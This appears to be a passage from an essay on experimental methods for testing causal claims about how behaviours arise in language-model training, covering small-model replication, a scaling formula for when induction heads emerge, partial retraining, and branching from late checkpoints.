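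The cheapest substitute is to repeat the experiment on smaller models, where a laboratory can afford to train with many seeds. This measures how often a result occurs in the smaller models, but the seed may matter more in them than in a large model, as Fehlauer and colleagues found. They also found that predictions of common words and grammatical words converged more reliably across seeds than those of rare words and words with more content. A small model is therefore probably a better guide to mechanisms that handle common patterns than to those that handle rare ones.

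Small models are more useful if they yield a formula that applies to larger ones. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of training updates before induction heads emerge as

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ,

where B is the batch size, C is the length of text the model reads at once, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the runs. Someone could use such a formula to predict when induction heads will form in a single large run. If they form on schedule, that is evidence about the character of the effect, and it is better evidence for having come from a prediction made in advance. If they don't, either the formula fails at that scale or something else is at work.

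Partial retraining repeats only the last stages of training, on the actual model. OpenAI could have done this for the GPT-4o update, because it makes such updates by further training an existing pretrained model. It could have repeated that training several times with the ratings signal and several times without it, using a fraction of the compute needed to start over. The retraining has to begin from the same model, though, because the same stage may have a different effect on a model with a different training history. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

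Each version also needs more than one run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares this to measuring the same object twice to find out how precise the ruler is. If repeating the same recipe shifts a score by five points, a five-point difference between two recipes is little evidence that changing the recipe had an effect.

Branching from a late checkpoint is the closest substitute for a singular claim, and it is practical if the suspected cause began late. Running ten branches with the cause and ten without it from a checkpoint 90% of the way through training takes as much computing as two full runs. If M already exists at the checkpoint, the branches can show only what keeps it there.

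Neither partial retraining nor branching can test a cause that was present from the start, such as the architecture. Experiments on small models can show that such a cause tends to produce M, and the checkpoints may contain the expected intermediate steps, but M might still have formed without it. Cartwright thinks we have to leave a single case undecided unless we have a good experiment or a great deal of background knowledge.
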